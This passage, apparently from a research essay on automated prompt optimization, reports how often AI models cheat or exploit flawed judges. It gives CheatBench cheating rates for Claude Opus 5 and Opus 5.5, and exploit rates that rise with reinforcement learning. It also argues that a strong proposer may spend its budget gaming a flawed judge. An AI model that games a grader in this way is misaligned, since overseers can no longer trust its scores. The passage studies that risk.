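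Training seems to matter at least as much as capability. AISI found no clear trend with capability across its models. On average over nine of CheatBench's categories, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases and Opus 5.5 in about 11%. In Thaman's benchmark, exploit rates rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning after the initial training. A team that upgrades its proposer therefore can't assume that the exploit rate will rise or that it will fall.

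In prompt search, real progress can stall early, as it often did after the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's runs. Their scoring was exact, so even the stronger proposers had almost nothing to exploit. With a flawed judge, a strong proposer might run out of real improvements within a round or two and have most of its budget left for proposals that can win only through luck or the judge's flaws. But GEPA's proposer revises one prompt at a time from that prompt's results on a few tasks, without a long record of its own failures, so the pressure that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe may never build up.
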